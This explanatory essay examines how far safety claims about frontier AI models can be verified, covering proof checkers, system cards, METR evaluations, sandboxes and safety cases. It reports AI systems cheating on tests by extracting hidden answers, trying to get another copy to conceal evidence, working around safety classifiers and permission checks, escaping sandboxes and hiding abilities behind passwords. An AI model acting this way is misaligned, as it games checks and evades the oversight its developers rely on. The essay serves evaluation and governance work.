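A proof checker also lets people trust an AI's work without knowing anything about the AI. Kang and Kim explain that checking whether a given text proves a given statement always finishes within a number of steps that can be calculated beforehand. The difficulty of the check depends on the length of the proof, not on the number of weights in the model that wrote it, so this approach avoids the problem that frontier models are thousands of times larger than the networks verifiers can handle.

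The same method works for programs. A developer can have a model write a program along with a proof that the program meets a specification, and reject anything that fails the check. The developer then doesn't need to prove that the model always writes correct code. Omohundro wants infrastructure to apply the same kind of check to AI systems, refusing any request that comes without a proof that it obeys the rules. The guarantee covers only the outputs that pass, but no others are used.

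The developer still has to get the specification right. Suppose it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet it, so the specification must also require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. Those two requirements are enough for sorting, but nobody has a complete specification for a web browser, and nobody knows what one would look like for advice to a patient or a plan for a company.

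AI has greatly reduced the work of finding proofs. In 2024, Dickson and Omohundro expected AI to get better at this, and by October 2026 OpenAI had released its roughly 700 mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean. AI has also reduced how much people have to read to check a proof, but by less. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which anyone checking the main results reads twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Someone still has to read those twelve carefully, and according to the release, AI agents reviewed it.

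Progress on software is harder to measure. An AI has converted zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, into Lean and proved that it works correctly. A later search found no bugs in the proved code, but it found one in a part that had no specification and another in the software that runs Lean programs. If AI could write a proof like seL4's in a few weeks, many more programs would be worth verifying, and a developer could redo the proof after each change. ARIA's eight projects are meant to test whether this works for software that people already depend on.

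## Which safety claims about frontier models hold up?

A proof checker can verify some of what AI models write. But to decide whether to release a model, developers mostly rely on test results and their own judgement. They publish their conclusions in system cards, long reports that accompany new models. These conclusions take several logical forms, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What could establish it | Example from 2026 |
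|---|---|---|
| "The model can do X" | One success that someone has checked | GPT-5.6 Sol can exploit bugs in its own tests |
| "The model cannot do X" | A proof that covers every prompt, tool and affordable form of extra training; failed attempts give partial support | Claude Opus 5.5 cannot replace the rare experts who could develop novel weapons |
| "It will never do X" | A proof, or a test of every possible input | No prompt fully defeats Claude Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards (Anthropic claims only to have found no evidence of one) |
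| "It does X at most at rate p in this use" | A random sample of that use, and a judge with a known error rate | Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies |
| "This action is blocked at the system's boundary" | A complete list of the ways out, with a check on each | Models that OpenAI is training cannot reach the live internet |
| "This output has been proved correct" | A proof that passes a reliable checker, and a specification that people have read | A theorem with a Lean proof in OpenAI's October release |

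### Showing that a model can do something

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on programming tasks (METR, 2026). In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests that would be run on its answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. These cases prove that GPT-5.6 Sol can exploit weaknesses in a test, and no later result can refute that.

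Dangerous abilities are harder to demonstrate because the decisive test would be too dangerous to run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a model at this level could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Testers can't let anyone make the weapon, so they use substitute tasks, which don't fully establish that the model has these capabilities. But wrongly assuming that it does causes little harm, since it only leads Anthropic to add safeguards that the model didn't need.

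### Why claims of inability are the weakest

The Opus 5.5 card also says that the model lacks "CB-2" capabilities, which would let it stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. This implies that no prompt, set of tools or affordable amount of further training would give the model this ability, but testers can try only a few of each.

Researchers have often found that earlier tests of a model missed much of what it could do. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and the share that a version of GPT-3 solved rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Better tools can have a similar effect. In 2024 John Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of commands for searching and editing code, and it fixed 12.5% of a collection of real software faults. When it was instead given some relevant files and had to answer directly, it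 fixed only 1.3%.

Further training can also reveal hidden abilities. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to conceal an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training them on a few good examples was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed many ways of improving finished models and estimated that most of them helped at least as much as using five times the training computation. When the improvement involved more training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

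A finding that a model can't do something can therefore go out of date even if the weights stay the same. A developer that has released the weights can't take them back when someone finds a better prompt.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by testing something easier than the dangerous task. A model that could run an AI research programme could surely fix a simple bug in a training script, so one that can't fix the bug, even with good prompts and tools, can't run the programme. But once models can fix the bug, the test no longer rules anything out. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this had happened to Anthropic by February 2026. Its tests could no longer rule out the level of autonomous research that would have required stricter precautions, so it relied on a survey of its employees.

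The argument that Opus 5.5 doesn't reach CB-2 rests partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly in Anthropic's tests, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The conclusion also assumes that these weaknesses would remain whatever a user did. Thezvi objected in *Claude Opus 5*, a review of an earlier card, that better instructions might fix such weaknesses, and that the relevant question is what a skilled user can get from the model. Anthropic says it holds its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It also released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1, so its precautions don't depend entirely on the model lacking the capability.

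A "not reached" verdict also depends on where the threshold is, and Anthropic has moved this one. thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the threshold used to cover models that could significantly help people make novel weapons. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's safety policy narrowed it to models that can functionally substitute for scarce experts. The new threshold is harder to reach, so a "not reached" verdict means less than it did before. There may be good reasons for the change, though thezvi doubts that a lack of experts is the only obstacle to making such weapons.

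Outside testing supports safety claims less than the term suggests. According to the Opus 5.5 card, the model is far from being able to replace Anthropic's researchers, AI has not produced a sustained doubling of the pace of development, and external tests are consistent with this. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. It says its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment. Testing on this scale could have exposed a huge jump in ability but would probably have missed a smaller one. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks, and that they often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap.

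### Three time horizons for one model

METR usually sums up a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same way, and its time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating:

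| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. The usual rule may underestimate the model, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the cheating doesn't solve this, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

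METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a sensible forecast, but a past trend can't show that a new model follows it, and checking this is one of the main reasons to test each model.

METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI had noticed the cheating, it would probably also have noticed worse behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This inference holds only if the worse behaviour is as easy to spot, and the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR adds that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It says ordinary pre-release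 testing can't determine whether they have, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### When a developer cannot rule something out

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could create unprecedented ones. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

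OpenAI could truthfully make this statement without having seen Astra carry out a single attack of that severity, as long as its tests no longer showed that Astra fell short. The conclusion therefore adds very little to the evidence. It is useful as a precaution, because it lets a company tighten its safeguards before anyone demonstrates the danger. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The company was also isolating its research systems more tightly, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during cyber testing. OpenAI formally classed Astra as Critical on 1 September.

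A developer that assumes a model has a dangerous ability whenever it can't rule that out will classify more and more models as dangerous, because the tests used to rule out abilities stop working as models improve. This is expensive and tempts the developer to settle doubts with a staff survey or a new definition.

### "Never", "rarely" and "low"

Careful developers avoid the word "never". In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", meaning a technique that gets around the model's cyber safeguards in the most serious way. This would be as true after an afternoon's search as after a year's, so readers learn little from it unless they know how many people searched, for how long and with what access.

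For rules that ban outputs because of their meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate for a stated use and a stated type of attacker. Anthropic gives a rate of this kind for Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies from internal use, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks and, very occasionally, starting other agents with the permission checks turned off. The figure leaves out whatever the monitoring missed, and outside customers may use the model differently, but a company can still use it to plan. If its use resembled Anthropic's and it generated a million replies a day, it should expect up to 100 such cases daily, plus any that monitoring would miss.

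Anthropic's "low" rating for the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is a judgement, not a measured rate. Much of the new evidence for Opus 5.5 came from an automated audit, which Anthropic says covers thousands of simulated scenarios but "still has limits" (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). By the rule of three, even 3,000 scenarios without a failure would bound the failure rate at no better than one in 1,000, and only for situations like those simulated. Anthropic has to support any stronger or broader claim with argument.

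In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated an earlier assessment that Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk. On 1 September, the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that had made Anthropic less certain. The rating got worse even though Mythos 5.1 had done better than Mythos 5 on the automated audit, because the incidents, which happened outside that audit, had shown that Anthropic had been too confident.

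### Blocked at the boundary

Engineers can check the boundary around a model without understanding the model itself, but they can still make mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that the company had tested, and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

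The first round of repairs didn't close every gap. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* recounts how, in September, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. By November OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and having teams of its strongest models try to break out. These tests can't prove that no way out remains. The problem isn't confined to OpenAI. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox weakness to read files it wasn't supposed to access. Anthropic rated this low in severity.

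A claim that dangerous actions are "blocked" can mean always or usually, depending on what blocks them. An exact monitor compares each action with a definite rule, so it can block every action that breaks the rule. A classifier predicts whether an action is dangerous and can be wrong, so someone has to measure how often it blocks dangerous actions. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic has added to screen coding agents' actions before they run. Anthropic has also released an open-source sandbox, so outside security teams can audit its boundary.

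A machine-checked proof supports a stronger claim than a classifier or a sandbox test does, but it covers only one output.

### Safety cases

A claim that a model is safe enough to release usually depends on several kinds of evidence, which a safety case can combine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written them in safety-critical industries. Britain began to require them from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The writer of a safety case divides the overall claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can examine.

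Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has much the same structure. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. This is a claim of inability, and the first limitation listed in the report is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

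Another main claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and is still unknown to Anthropic. The four arguments for this claim are based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and tests of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

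Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose that each of the four pieces of evidence is four times as likely to turn up if the model is fine as if it is misaligned. Starting from even odds, all four together multiply the odds in the model's favour by $4^4 = 256$, which leaves a probability of misalignment of

$$\frac{1}{1+4^4} = \frac{1}{257}.$$

If all four share a flaw, together they may be worth little more than one alone, which would leave a probability of one in five. Evaluation awareness could be such a flaw, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would distort both the alignment tests and Anthropic's experience with earlier models. Anthropic also lists this as a limitation.

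A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed, and missed the dangers it should have identified.

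On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed building safety cases for frontier training, so that a developer would have to justify continuing a run as well as releasing the finished model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Under them, developers would penalise models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks and track whether models recognise when they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. Developers would also keep agent records that nobody can alter and use live monitoring that can automatically pause a run. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In his post on Astra 6.1, thezvi says the full plan might not be enough but would be a vast improvement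 on current practice.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release. However, OpenAI's own staff and a committee of its foundation's board oversee these decisions. An outside regulator who could reject a safety case would have less reason to want it to succeed.

Evidence against releasing a model is much easier to collect than evidence for it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests showed it was more deceptive about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to exceed its permissions. A modest number of bad cases can justify cancelling a release, but releasing the model would have required evidence about cases nobody had tested.

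### What the rules ask for

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish each year how they find and reduce catastrophic risks (Aesop Academy, 2026). It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that wrongly said its model couldn't help make a weapon would therefore not break this rule if it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

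The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a single process meant to satisfy both laws. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that, under the EU rules, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. These reviews are sensible because claims that a model can't do something go out of date, although a new prompt can spread in much less than six months.

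Neither law requires a proof of safety or sets a maximum failure rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't recommend either, because it reviews the scientific evidence for governments and makes no policy recommendations. Amer and colleagues think policymakers should not demand impossible safeguards. They would ask developers to state exactly what they are assuring, and to separate what they have proved from what they have measured and what they expect.

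In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on capabilities. OpenAI has also proposed international standards that would define what counts as "high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that these standards would not automatically require governments to approve or review models before release.

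A later proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, goes further and calls for companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability limit (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). They leave open who would enforce this. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor how the models work.

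OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed the kind of improvement that Kojima and colleagues found in 2022. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because they come from its internal code.
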